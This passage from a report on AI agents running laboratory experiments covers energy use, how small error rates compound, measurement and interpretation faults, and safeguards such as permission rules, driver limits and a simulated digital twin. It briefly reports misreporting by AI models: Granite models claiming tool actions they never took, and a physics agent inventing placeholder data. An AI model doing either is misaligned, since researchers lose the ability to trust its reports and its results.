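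The choice of potential also affects energy use. Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026) compared three well-known types in *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*. MACE was the most accurate but required significant computation. A laboratory that needs only a rough ranking of materials may do better with a simpler type.

Language models take far more energy to train than narrow models, but many more people share them. *Where Should Agents Live?* gives 6.4 million GPU-hours for training Meta's Llama 3 70B. At 700 watts per chip, that comes to about 4.5 million kWh. Dividing this energy among a billion calls would add 4.5 Wh to each, nearly as much as the 5.5 Wh that an average call used in the gas-separation campaign. With 100 billion calls, the addition would be only 0.045 Wh. A laboratory can do this calculation for a commercial model only if the developer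 discloses both the training energy and the number of calls.

### Laboratory equipment

Physical experiments can use much more energy than the software that chooses them. A fume hood, the ventilated cabinet that draws vapours away from the chemist, is a good example. Most of its energy use is indirect, because the building has to heat or cool the fresh air that replaces the air the hood removes. Suppose a hood removes 0.3 cubic metres of air per second and the building has to warm the replacement air by 15 °C. A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kg, and warming each kilogram by one degree takes about 1,000 joules, so the heating power is

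$$0.3 \times 1.2 \times 1{,}000 \times 15 = 5{,}400 \text{ watts}.$$

The table compares the agent's energy use with three other loads. All the inputs are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and a laboratory should replace them with its own meter readings.

| Equipment | Assumption | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fume hood | 5.4 kW of heating | 5.4 kWh of heat per hour |
| Ultra-cold freezer | 600 watts on average, all day | 14 kWh per day |
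| Furnace | 1.5 kW on average for eight hours | 12 kWh per run |
| Pipetting robot and plate reader | 200 watts together for four hours | 0.8 kWh per campaign |

On these assumptions, the language models in the gas-separation campaign used as much energy as ten minutes of heating for the hood, or slightly more than the robot and plate reader would use in four hours. (A heat pump would supply the hood's heat with perhaps a third as much electricity.)

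Óptima's droplet campaign lasted 2 hours and 38 minutes, used 7.75 million input tokens and 97,000 output tokens, and cost $15.45. Its language-model energy use was about 0.7 kWh estimated from the tokens, or 1.2 kWh estimated from the price, which is equivalent to 270 to 440 watts averaged over the campaign. Language models can therefore use more power than small benchtop instruments but still account for a small part of the total in a laboratory with hoods and furnaces.

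A laboratory deciding whether to use an agent should count only the energy that the decision changes. This excludes the freezer, which runs either way, but includes the extra energy used by equipment that stays on while the agent is processing. In the dye experiment, the agent's part took about 15 minutes over the whole campaign. If a campaign with the same delays needed the fume hood described above, the hood would use 1.4 kWh of heat during those 15 minutes.

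A full audit would meter the instruments, the ventilation and the local computers, and add the provider's energy figure for the language model. Möller and colleagues report the time, tokens and cost of the droplet campaign, which are enough to estimate the language models' energy use but not the robot's. The energy use of large shared facilities can be just as hard to estimate. The doctoral student knew of no published energy data for the synchrotron (a powerful X-ray source) used in the project, and had to estimate its energy use from more general figures.

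### Energy per successful goal

A model that uses little energy per attempt can still waste energy if it often fails. The energy per successful goal accounts for these failures. It equals $E/p$, where $E$ is the energy per attempted goal and $p$ is the success rate.

Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, tested four open models on the same 30 conversations. Each conversation required several tool calls, and the benchmark's software checked whether the calls had produced the right final state. The team measured the energy of the whole processing chip, in joules:

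| Model | Energy per goal attempted | Success rate | Energy per successful goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 983 | 86% | 1,145 |
| Granite 8B | 1,860 | 0% | undefined |
| gpt-oss 20B | 2,223 | 78% | 2,834 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3,458 | 76% | 4,546 |

Granite used less energy per attempt than gpt-oss and finished every conversation, but it never succeeded. In the cases the team inspected, it either wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so the tools did not run, or reported actions it had not taken. Similar Granite models have a success rate of about 7.5% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Even at that rate, Granite would use about 25,000 joules per success, nearly nine times as much as gpt-oss.

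The largest model in the table, Qwen3 30B, used the least energy. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so total parameter count is a poor guide to energy use.

Panigrahy and colleagues also compared agents with a single call to the same model. If an agent uses $R$ times as much energy per attempt, it uses less per success only if

$$p_{\text{agent}} > R\,p_{\text{single}}.$$

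An agent that uses ten times as much energy can meet this condition only when the single call fails more than 90% of the time. In 41 comparisons where both methods succeeded at least ten times, the agent used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per success as the single call. For example, Qwen3 solved 48 of 50 school-level word problems with a single call and 45 as an agent. In a typical case, the single call used 142 joules and the agent used 853, because the agent made a plan, solved the problem twice and wrote a final answer.

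The result reversed on an exact calculation that the models could rarely do in text. Mistral 7B got it right in only 3 of 30 single calls. As an agent with a calculator, it used only 4% as much energy per correct answer as it did in single calls. So the extra energy was worthwhile when a tool did something the model did badly. These were short problems, and the agents never checked their own answers, so the ratios may not hold for long scientific campaigns.

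A laboratory can use the same rule to choose between an agent and an optimiser, but it has to include the energy of the experiments. Suppose the experiments use $X$ with either method. The agent then uses less energy per success if

$$\frac{p_{\text{agent}}}{p_{\text{optimiser}}} > \frac{E_{\text{agent}}+X}{E_{\text{optimiser}}+X}.$$

By the estimates above, the agent uses 888 Wh and the optimiser 22 Wh. If the experiments are simulations that use almost no energy, the agent has to succeed 40 times as often to match the optimiser's energy use per success. If they are 80 furnace runs at 12 kWh each, it has to succeed only 0.1% more often. The agent's own energy use is therefore a strong argument against using it for quick simulations, but a very weak one for energy-intensive experiments.

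### Cost and reliability in particle physics

*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably agents could write the code for a standard analysis of the Higgs boson. A fixed program set the order of the steps. At each step, one agent gave instructions and another wrote the code, with a limited number of attempts to correct errors.

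The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 219 times on each of three steps. It succeeded 58% of the time at preparing the data, 88% at separating the signal from the background, and 74% at sorting the results into categories. If failures at different steps were unrelated, 38% of complete analyses would be correct.

This makes it important to check each step before starting the next. If every step uses the same energy, repeating the whole analysis until it works takes the energy of $3/(0.58 \times 0.88 \times 0.74) \approx 7.9$ steps on average. Repeating only the step that failed takes $1/0.58 + 1/0.88 + 1/0.74 \approx 4.2$. The saving depends on detecting the failures. The researchers could do this by comparing each output with a known correct answer, but someone analysing a new experiment has no such answer. Some of the failures would also be easy to miss, because in 23 cases the agent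 had invented placeholder data.

The team also tried other models, with about ten trials per step. Only 9 of the 20 models ever succeeded at every step. The smaller and openly available models generally cost less but failed more often, and repeated corrections sometimes offset part of the saving. Costs in dollars can be a misleading measure of energy use. The open model gpt-oss-120b appeared almost free because it ran on the laboratory's own computers, but those computers still used electricity.

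### One agent or several

Developers often divide a job among several agents so that one can check another's work. Astekin, Tun and colleagues measured the energy this uses in five kinds of software work, including writing code and finding security flaws (*Engineering Sustainable Agents*, 2026). They ran six open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters on three computers. The table also gives accuracy on one of the jobs, log parsing, which means extracting the fixed pattern from a computer's log messages. The last column counts the setups with the best trade-offs, meaning that no alternative was better in one respect without being worse in another.

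| Arrangement | Average energy | Accuracy at log parsing | Setups with the best trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question to the model | 1 | 34.5% | 36 |
| One agent | 1.20 times | 31.2% | 23 |
| Two agents | 3.06 times | 27.6% | 6 |
| Four agents | 6.36 times | 26.1% | 1 |

Using four agents gave the highest average accuracy only for finding security flaws; asking the model directly did best on the other four tasks. Better instructions sometimes helped much more than extra agents. Adding three worked examples raised accuracy in log parsing from 3.4% to 54.3%, but examples lowered the success rate for writing code from 97.3% to 92.7%.

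*Where Should Agents Live?* reports a similar result for agents repairing simulated faults in telephone networks. With one model, teams of agents used up to 23.9 times as much energy as a single agent, and with another, up to 4.0 times as much. The teams did not consistently repair more faults. Communication between agents used energy mainly because the receiving agent had to process the text, while sending it took less than 0.25% of the energy.

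Both studies used small models, and stronger ones may work together better. Even so, a laboratory should add an agent only after tests show that it catches errors or improves results. Removing an agent, however, may also remove a useful check. Ordinary code can do some checks using very little energy, such as confirming that the volumes in a recipe add up to the size of the well.

### Reducing energy use without losing reliability

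In a long campaign, the most effective way to save energy is often to have the agent write a program for the routine work, which roughly halved a single agent's token use in Óptima's tests. However, a program can repeat a mistake undetected. In the droplet campaign, the program recorded an impossible mixture as the worst possible result, which kept the optimiser's next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol, although the best mixture turned out to contain about 50%. The corrected program repeated a failed measurement up to twice and, if it still failed, treated it as missing. A laboratory can check for this kind of fault beforehand by giving the program a deliberately failed measurement.

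Caching saves energy without changing what the model reads, provided that fixed instructions come first in the context and new results last. Providers delete cached calculations after a period without use, which matters in slow experiments such as the flow-chemistry campaign, where results arrived about once an hour. By Couch's factors, reading a 72,000-token context from the cache takes 2.8 Wh, and processing it again takes 28 Wh. A program can collect several results before calling the agent, which reduces the number of calls, but a fault may then go unnoticed for longer. Leaving outdated information at the start of the context to preserve the cache is also risky. If a reagent or a safety limit has changed, the laboratory should correct the context, even though this uses more energy.

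Shortening the context saves energy on every later call. In the earlier example of 50 calls and 3.45 million input tokens, replacing the history with a 5,000-token summary after 25 calls would cut the total by a third, to about 2.3 million. But a summary can leave out something important, such as the change in lighting time that the model in the Liverpool experiment apparently lost track of. It is safer to keep the full record in a database and have ordinary code add the current conditions and best results to each new context.

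Smaller models can do simple steps, such as converting a request into a fixed format. *Where Should Agents Live?* cites measurements in which a model with 1 billion parameters used about 5% as much energy per token as one with 70 billion. Suppose the small model tries first, a check accepts its answer with probability $p$, and the large model takes over otherwise. If the two use $s$ and $L$ per attempt, the average energy is

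$$s + (1-p)L,$$

which is less than $L$ whenever $p$ is greater than $s/L$. With a ratio of 5%, the small model saves energy if the check accepts more than one answer in twenty. The weak point is the check, because a wrong answer that passes it goes straight into the experiment. Small models are therefore a poor choice for steps such as interpreting an unexpected reading, where no simple check exists.

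Retries should also be limited. Panigrahy and colleagues interrupted an agent's work and found that on reasoning problems, each failed attempt used about as much energy as a successful one. On tasks with tools, an attempt that waited until it timed out could use more than four times as much energy as a successful one. The particle-physics team allowed up to five corrections in its main test because further attempts rarely helped.

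Where experiments use a lot of energy, running fewer of them can save more than all these changes to the software. Avoiding one 12 kWh furnace run would save as much energy as the language models used in about 13 gas-separation campaigns. Óptima avoided some repetition in the droplet campaign by transferring 18 valid measurements to the corrected search. In the cobalt-catalyst campaign, where most evaluations failed, it recommended improving the starting structures instead of running more calculations. Repeats that show how much a measurement varies are worth keeping, because without them a laboratory may mistake a lucky reading for a better recipe and spend far more energy following it up.

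## How experiments fail when an agent runs them

An experiment can go wrong at five stages. The agent may plan badly or turn a good plan into the wrong commands. The equipment may carry out correct commands badly. The instrument may give a false reading, or the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate one. A check that catches errors at one stage can be useless at another.

### How small error rates add up

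Laboratory procedures usually have many steps, and one bad step can spoil the rest. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, the whole procedure succeeds with probability $p^n$. A ten-step procedure works 90% of the time if each step works 99% of the time, but only 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time.

This formula assumes that a failure at one step does not change the chance of failure at another. Real failures are often linked. If someone has loaded the wrong stock solution, every step that uses it fails. In an extreme case, the same 5% of runs might fail at every step while the other 95% never fail. The whole procedure would then succeed 95% of the time, the same rate as each step.

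Recovery from errors changes the result much more. Suppose a check detects a share $c$ of the failed steps, and the agent repeats each of those steps once with the same chance of success as before. The probability of success at each step becomes

$$p + (1-p)\,c\,p.$$

For a ten-step procedure, the overall success rates are:

| Success rate per step | No recovery | Check detects 80% of failures | Check detects every failure |
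|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | 89% | 98% |
| 90% | 35% | 75% | 90% |

An agent that often makes mistakes but notices them can therefore do better than a more careful one that never checks. In the middle row, with 80% detection, about five-sixths of the remaining step failures are ones the check missed, which more retries can't fix.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. That is often wrong for language models, because a model that misunderstands something may misunderstand it again. In the Liverpool experiment, restarted copies of the model often repeated the mistake about the platinum salt.

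### Errors in the plan

A robot carries out a wrong plan as smoothly as a right one, so planning errors rarely set off an alarm. Ordinary code can catch some errors in quantities, but hazards omitted from the plan are harder to catch because the code has nothing to check.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 language models on their knowledge of laboratory safety. The test had 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 laboratory situations for which the models had to list hazards or predict the result of a particular mistake. In one situation, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates, and the model has to list the risks that remain even if everyone uses the equipment correctly.

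OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, at 87%, but no model reached 70% on listing hazards. The models did best at naming the most common hazards, averaging 70%, and worst at naming the ways someone could carry out the procedure improperly, averaging 53%. An agent that plans an experiment has to identify hazards without a set of answers to choose from.

The scoring favoured long answers because a model that listed more hazards was more likely to include the expected ones. The small model GPT-4o-mini came first, at 68%, but GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini both overtook it when the researchers required every model to list exactly three, five or ten hazards.

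The wrong answers often sounded reasonable. In one question, GPT-4o had to pick the pair of chemicals that is more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest. It chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both damage the liver, but their effects only add up. The right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. In the open-ended situations, models tended to focus on a few hazards that seemed especially dangerous and omit others.

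The newest models in this test date from early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to how often current models fail. One result may still be useful to a laboratory that plans to give its agent a safety manual. Zhou and colleagues found that a standard method of looking up reference text and adding it to the context often made the answers worse. The laboratory should therefore test its agent with and without the manual.

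A more reliable check is for ordinary code to attach a fixed hazard sheet for each chemical in the plan, and for someone who knows the chemistry to read the plan and the sheets. That person also has to be willing to disagree with the agent. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 30% expressed moderate to high trust in language models' suggestions about experiments.

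### Errors in translating the plan into commands

In a system with several agents, the first translation step is to send the request to the right agent. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (Acharya, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this works in a system built mainly at PNNL. The system helps scientists study catalysts but does not operate laboratory equipment. A supervisor agent passes each request to one of six others, which do jobs such as searching the literature, analysing data or simulating how metal nanoparticles grow.

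The team had two other language models write 120 test requests, 20 for each agent. The supervisor chose the right agent for 108 of them, or 90%. It routed every literature request correctly but only 15 of the 20 simulation requests. Single words caused some of the errors. One request for a "statistical analysis" of particle sizes went to the data-analysis agent, although only the image-processing agent could handle it. The word "job" probably caused other errors, because three of the agents submit computing jobs.

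The system completed 97.5% of the requests, but a request counted as complete if the system replied within ten minutes and the reply was neither empty nor a refusal. Nobody checked whether the replies were correct. Only 108 requests reached the right agent, so at least nine of the 117 completed requests had gone to the wrong agent or to none.

The same system then attempted 2,786 questions from ChemBench, a standard chemistry test. It completed 90.5% of them and scored 61% for correctness. That score seems to leave out the questions it failed to complete, because in general chemistry it completed only 87% of the questions but scored 93% for correctness. If so, it answered about 55% of all the questions correctly. On questions about toxicity and safety, it scored 42%.

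These tests allowed no human help, but in normal use a scientist can reword a request or choose the agent directly. When four scientists tried the system on tasks from their own work, it completed all but one. The supervisor had not passed that request to the right agent, and the task worked once the user selected the agent by hand. The system ran on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, so routing errors may be less common with newer models. With any model, completing a task is different from doing it correctly, and a laboratory should check which of the two a success rate measures.

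#### Agents at an atomic force microscope

Translation errors matter more when the commands move equipment. An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it, and a wrong command can damage the tip or the sample. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected language models to such a microscope and gave them 100 tasks on the real instrument. One agent looked up the microscope's documentation, then wrote and ran Python code to control the instrument. Another agent adjusted and analysed the images. Of the tasks, 69 needed more than one software tool and 17 needed both agents.

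GPT-4o succeeded 65% of the time and the older GPT-3.5 33% of the time. GPT-4o's success rate was 88% on tasks that needed only the documentation, 33% on tasks that needed only image analysis, and 23% on tasks that needed both. The 23% is roughly what we would expect if the two steps failed independently, since 88% of 33% is 29%.

Errors in the code were GPT-4o's most common problem and affected 22% of its attempts. In another 15%, the model departed from its instructions. The two kinds of error can look very different in the laboratory. Faulty code often crashes, and the agent can use the error message to try again. A program that does something nobody requested may run perfectly. (The published figures do not fit together well. The total error rate for GPT-4o is 29%, which matches neither the 65% success rate nor the sum of the separate error types.)

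Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the other models in earlier tests of knowledge about materials, but it was considerably worse than GPT-4o at operating the microscope. Mandal and colleagues suspected that their own software was the cause, so they connected Claude in a different way and got similar results. A model's score on written questions is therefore weak evidence that it can operate an instrument. GPT-4o's results also changed substantially with small changes in the wording of its instructions, so a laboratory that edits its instructions should repeat its tests.

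All four models in this study date from 2024 or earlier. Language models have become far better at writing code since then, so these percentages are a poor basis for predicting how a current agent would perform.

#### Catching translation errors

Many translation errors are easy to catch before the experiment starts. The software can require every command to use a strict format and the expected units, and reject any value outside the permitted range. A trial run with water, or with no liquid, can reveal a wrong position or a missing step.

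The software should also confirm that each result belongs to the right experiment. In Óptima's droplet campaign, the instrument received requests and returned results through shared channels that carried no identification numbers, so the software could have attached a late result to the wrong mixture. Möller and colleagues therefore ran one experiment at a time, and the software accepted a result only if the returned recipe matched the requested one.

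### Errors in physical execution

If a robot adds too much acid to a sample, nobody can restore the sample from a copy as they could a damaged file. Repeating the experiment, unlike rerunning a program, uses more material, which may be the last of a patient's tissue or the product of a week's work. The data may not show the error, since a pipetting robot's log may list the commanded volume even if the tip dispensed a different amount. As noze notes in its review of the Model Hardware Standard, isolating the agent's software cannot contain an error that moves a robot arm or wastes hours of sample preparation.

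#### Foam at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech tested the Model Hardware Standard on a common method for measuring how much protein a sample contains. The method needs a pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a cow protein, by matching its transfers to an expert's on the same plate.

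Claude settled on pipetting speeds of about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution. According to noze, Genentech's automation specialists considered both speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or detect liquid.

Thick solutions foam easily, and bubbles change the volume the robot draws up, interfere with its liquid-level sensors and distort the final optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more bubbles. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise the foaming as a physical failure instead of a software bug. They told it to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a set of reusable instructions for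 handling liquids.

*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes the same events, but its account seems to come from Anthropic's announcement and so adds little independent support. None of the three accounts gives the number of ruined wells or the duration of the problem.

Retrying with different settings makes sense for many software faults, because a failed attempt usually leaves the starting conditions unchanged. In the foaming well, however, each attempt made the next one less likely to work. In the earlier calculation, if each step succeeds 95% of the time and a check detects 80% of failures, a ten-step procedure works 89% of the time when a retry is as good as a first attempt. If only half the retries work, this falls to 74%. An agent should therefore have a separate rule for retries that touch a sample, such as using a fresh well or stopping after one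 attempt.

A camera helped in a similar case at Tetsuwan Scientific, a laboratory-automation company. noze reports that a camera detected bubbles in a tube that the robot arm was holding. The system looked for other connected equipment and messaged the staff to propose spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge, which removes bubbles. Tetsuwan's system had an image of the problem, whereas Claude at Genentech apparently had to work from error messages. The systems also differed in other ways, so the camera may not be the whole explanation.

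#### Deliberate faults at Carnegie Mellon

A laboratory can cause faults on purpose to test whether its system detects them. The Carnegie Mellon team tried six: a missing plate, a plate turned the wrong way, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

This is the right kind of test, and according to noze it is the only published evidence on safe behaviour under the standard. But it covered only six faults. Even if those had been a random sample of everything that can go wrong, a system that misses a third of all faults would still block all six about 9% of the time.

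The six faults were also relatively easy to detect, because each was present before the procedure started and a camera or status message could reveal it. Foam forms partway through a procedure, in a well that looked normal at the start, so a check before the first movement cannot catch it. A better set of test faults would include some that develop during a run, such as a partly blocked pipette tip, a slowly leaking seal or a reagent that runs out after the fifth sample.

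Physical faults that stop the equipment are usually the least harmful. According to Sisson, work at the A-Lab in Berkeley halts if a sample spills or a starting material runs out. The laboratory loses time, but its staff know something went wrong. A robot that carried on with an empty bottle would produce a full set of false results. To catch this, a laboratory can weigh containers before and after dispensing or include a sample whose correct result is already known.

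### Errors in measurement

An agent normally receives a measurement as a number in its context. If the instrument has failed, the number may look like any other, or the software may have replaced it with something else.

#### The contact-angle campaign

In Óptima's droplet campaign, a robot mixed liquids, placed droplets on a surface and photographed them against a light. Software then traced each droplet's outline and calculated its contact angle, the angle between the surface and the droplet's edge, which is low when the droplet spreads out. The operator asked for a mixture of ethanol and the surfactant SDS whose droplets had a contact angle within one degree of 65°.

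Óptima chose its first two mixtures based on published work, and the better one gave 71.4°. Because the program recorded every failed experiment as 180°, it then treated two different events as the same bad result.

In the first event, the optimiser proposed 60% ethanol, but the robot could reach only about 50% with the available stock solutions and well size. The program recorded 180° for a droplet that never existed, which kept the optimiser's next eight suggestions below 20%. Óptima found that the optimiser's upper limit was unreachable and, with the operator's approval, lowered it to 50%. It then started a new campaign with the 13 valid results from the old one.

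The second event was a measurement failure that happened twice, on mixtures containing between 30% and 36% ethanol, close to the best ones found by then. The experimenter discovered that the light behind the droplet had moved slightly, so the software could no longer find the droplet's outline. It recorded 180° for both mixtures, although the mixtures were fine.

A simplified calculation shows how much harm one such number can do. Suppose the average angle so far is 75°, and the optimiser's surrogate model assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the failed mixture and an untested one nearby. If there are no other measurements in the area and no noise, a true reading of 70° would give this prediction for the untested mixture:

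$$75 + 0.5 \times (70 - 75) = 72.5°.$$

With the false reading, the prediction becomes

$$75 + 0.5 \times (180 - 75) = 127.5°.$$

The optimiser would then avoid the untested mixture too. A missing value would have left the prediction at 75° and the uncertainty high, which might have led the optimiser to test that mixture.

When Óptima reviewed the results, it identified the 180° rule as the problem. It proposed a third campaign that reused the valid measurements, repeated any that failed and left out those that failed again. All five experiments in this campaign produced an angle at the first attempt, so the campaign never tested the new rule for handling failures. The best result was 68.1°.

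The operator had time for one more experiment and let Óptima choose it. The agent combined the most ethanol allowed with the best amount of SDS found so far and got 67.8°. It concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65° and recommended repeating the measurement before trying different ingredients. The advice was sensible but relied heavily on a single measurement at the edge of the permitted range.

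During the campaign, nobody told Óptima about the light. The agent could find the recording error because it could read the files containing the program and its results, but it had no access to the camera images or the lamp's position. If the light had stayed out of place, the repeats could have failed for the same reason, leaving a gap in the data where good mixtures were likely. Möller and colleagues conclude that agents need access to sensor data and the state of the equipment. A simpler precaution would be to measure a standard droplet with a known angle every hour or so and stop the campaign if the reading changes.

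#### A yield of exactly zero

The flow-chemistry campaign shows how much the raw data can help. The first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero, and the robot's software marked the analysis as successful. The operator asked Óptima to find out whether the reaction had made no product or the analysis had failed to detect it.

The robot measured yields by nuclear magnetic resonance, in which each type of molecule produces a signal at a characteristic position. Óptima downloaded the complete record and confirmed that the instrument had run the intended measurement. It then estimated the background noise and checked the region where the product's signal should have been. It found no real peak there, but it did find a strong signal elsewhere, probably from a compound related to one of the reagents. The instrument was therefore working, and the zero yield was genuine.

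Óptima also ran a small program that would halt the campaign after five experiments in a row with no yield or no detectable signal, since that suggests a broken instrument. The right threshold depends on how often experiments give no product even when the instrument works. In this campaign, only 2 of the 23 valid experiments gave no product, so five in a row would have been very suspicious. In an earlier campaign on the same reaction and robot, planned by people with an optimiser, 27 of 50 gave none. If those had come in random order, the rule would more likely than not have stopped the campaign at least once when nothing was wrong. Running a reaction with a known yield after two or three zeros would test the instrument better, though it would use up one experiment.

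### Errors in interpretation

Even if the measurement is correct, the agent may conclude too much from it. These errors are hard to detect because the agent usually explains its conclusion clearly and confidently. For example, the Liverpool model wrote that changes in platinum and SDS made little difference, which contradicted measurements in its own record.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the A-Lab. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days without human help. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Sisson reports that the paper later received a correction. The robots had mixed and heated real powders, and the X-ray measurements were real, but the researchers doubted what those measurements proved. Automated interpretation can go wrong in this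 way whether or not the software includes a language model, and faster experiments increase the number of claims that somebody has to check.

An agent can also prevent errors of interpretation. In one simulation campaign, Óptima looked for laser molecules that were bright, had the right colour and had an unambiguous structure. An optimiser with several aims keeps all the best trade-offs, which can include a useless molecule that does extremely well on one aim. In this case, it kept a rigid molecule that gave almost no light. A program that simply kept every such trade-off would have listed this molecule among the best, but Óptima flagged it as impractical and warned that all its own conclusions rested on a quick approximate calculation.

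Discarding a result and repeating the experiment can be good judgement or a serious mistake, depending on why the result was bad. The agent at Carnegie Mellon discarded a plate and repeated the experiment with lower doses because the expected curve fitted the data poorly ($R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit, had fallen below 0.9). This was the right decision because the highest doses had saturated the reading. But a poor fit can also mean that the sample behaves unexpectedly, which may be the most interesting result of the campaign. An agent that repeats every experiment until the expected curve fits would discard such results and report only those that agree with the theory.

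A laboratory can reduce this risk by writing down the criteria for rejecting a measurement before the campaign starts, and by keeping every rejected result and the agent's reason for rejecting it. For any result that matters, someone should repeat the experiment and measure the outcome by a different method. Asking the same model to review its own conclusion is a weaker check, because the second answer may repeat the first one's mistake.

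## Setting limits, checks and human approval

A laboratory can stop a mistake when the agent makes a request, before the equipment moves, during the run, when a result looks wrong, or when someone reviews the findings. A safeguard at each stage misses some failures that another can catch. RoBridge, the software that connected Óptima to its flow-chemistry robot, has several of these safeguards.

### What the agent may request

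RoBridge runs on the robot's own computer. It lets the agent freely read the robot's manual, status and list of capabilities. To make the robot do anything, the agent has to send a request, which RoBridge accepts or rejects by fixed rules.

RoBridge allows only one active campaign, so a second program, or a forgotten copy of the first, cannot change the settings halfway through an experiment or use up reagents that the other program needs. It also tracks whether the robot is being set up, ready or waiting for its next run, and rejects any request that does not fit that state. These rules stop conflicting and badly timed commands, but a correctly written request for a useless or dangerous experiment can still pass them.

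A shorter list of permitted actions rules out more mistakes. The agent in the dye experiment could submit only four volumes, so it could not overheat a sample. But a short list also restricts what an agent can discover. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiment-as-Code Labs*, argue that agents need to explore in real laboratories, because someone operating an instrument can notice an unexpected clue and change course. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read almost everything while strictly limiting what it can change.

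#### Limits in the driver, and who sets them

Under the Model Hardware Standard, the driver should also reject a command that would take a device outside its limits, even if the agent has misunderstood its instructions. This stops extreme values, such as a temperature typed with an extra zero.

Anthropic leaves the choice of limits largely to the device's users. If a user forgets a limit or gives the wrong number, the driver will enforce the limits as the user set them.

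The right limit can also depend on what is in the container. A limit of 150 °C may suit a hot plate that heats water, but it is too high for diethyl ether, which boils at 35 °C and catches fire easily. The manufacturer knows what the hot plate can withstand but not what a laboratory will put on it. A scientist who knows the sample may not know the hot plate, and has a reason to set loose limits if tight ones slow the work.

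One solution is to divide responsibility for setting limits. The manufacturer sets limits that nobody can exceed, the laboratory's safety staff set tighter ones for the room and its chemicals, and the person running a campaign may tighten them further but not loosen them. The agent can read the limits but not edit them.

### Checks before the equipment moves

RoBridge compares the requested conditions with what the equipment can do at that moment. This catches requests based on an outdated manual or a replaced part, but it depends on an accurate description of the equipment. Like the operator's table, the flow-chemistry robot's general description omitted the fact that the lamp had only five settings, so a check against that description would have accepted a brightness the lamp could not produce.

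Values that are individually acceptable can also be incompatible. The session log of Möller and colleagues records an early failure in which the measurement time did not match the chosen measurement protocol. RoBridge had apparently accepted the request, and the operator had to tell Óptima which value to correct.

Before any chemistry can start, a technician at the site has to log in and certify that the vials are in the right places. The technician can catch swapped vials, which no check of the request can detect because the request itself is correct. The robot would carry it out as written, but with the wrong chemical. The technician can still miss a vial whose contents don't match its label, or one that somebody moves later.

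*A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes software that compares photographs of a pipetting robot's deck, the surface that holds its plates and tips, with the written protocol. The software marks each position as correct, empty, misplaced or unexpected. It does not measure liquid volumes or detect a single missing tip. It also cannot stop an operator from starting the run after a warning, because the developers kept it separate from the robot's controls to make it easy to install. A laboratory that runs an agent overnight would need the warning to block the run, since nobody may be there to read it.

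#### VERID's simulated run

Google's VERID (Verified Infrastructure for Discovery Laboratories) simulates every part of an experiment before the robot carries it out. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with a pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate reader. Its central component is a digital twin, a software copy of the equipment's current state. The twin records the position of every item on the deck, the calculated volume and liquid height in every well, and the remaining pipette tips, and it keeps this record from one run to the next.

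The agent writes the experiment as a series of short programs. For each one, VERID copies the twin and runs the program on the copy, skipping any waiting time. The simulation fails if the program would pipette into a plate with its lid on, draw from an empty well, overfill a well, run out of tips or make the robot hit something. If the program passes, the agent can submit it to the robot, and VERID checks it again against the latest state before anything moves.

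In one experiment, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips needed at least 72.0 millimetres, but the trough was only 71.2 millimetres long. An experienced technician might have missed the 0.8-millimetre difference. The agent changed the plan, mixing the dye with seven tips and then taking samples with four at a time.

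The new plan passed the simulation but introduced a different error. Mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside seven of the eight tips. The film washed out into the samples and added about 4.9 microlitres to the intended 12. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so its reading looked about 28% too low. To find the cause, the agent repeated the mixing with the first tip dry instead of the eighth, and the low reading moved to the first tip. The simulator could not have predicted the error because its model of the tips did not include a film of liquid.

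Another experiment went wrong in a similar way when the agent had to dilute dyes in 11 steps, halving the concentration each time. For three of the four dyes, the concentration fell only 1.4- to 1.5-fold per step. At 1.45-fold, the last well would contain about 34 times as much dye as intended. The agent suggested poor mixing as the cause. The human operator watched a video taken from the side and saw dense dye collecting at the bottom of the wells, where some pipette tips were pressed against the floor. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over a greater height increased the average dilution to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold per step.

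A simulated run stops impossible movements and accounting errors but misses physical effects that the simulation leaves out. Delley and colleagues do not report how many faulty programs the simulator caught or missed. VERID also has rules against hazardous chemical combinations, but the published experiments used only food colouring and water, so they did not test those rules.

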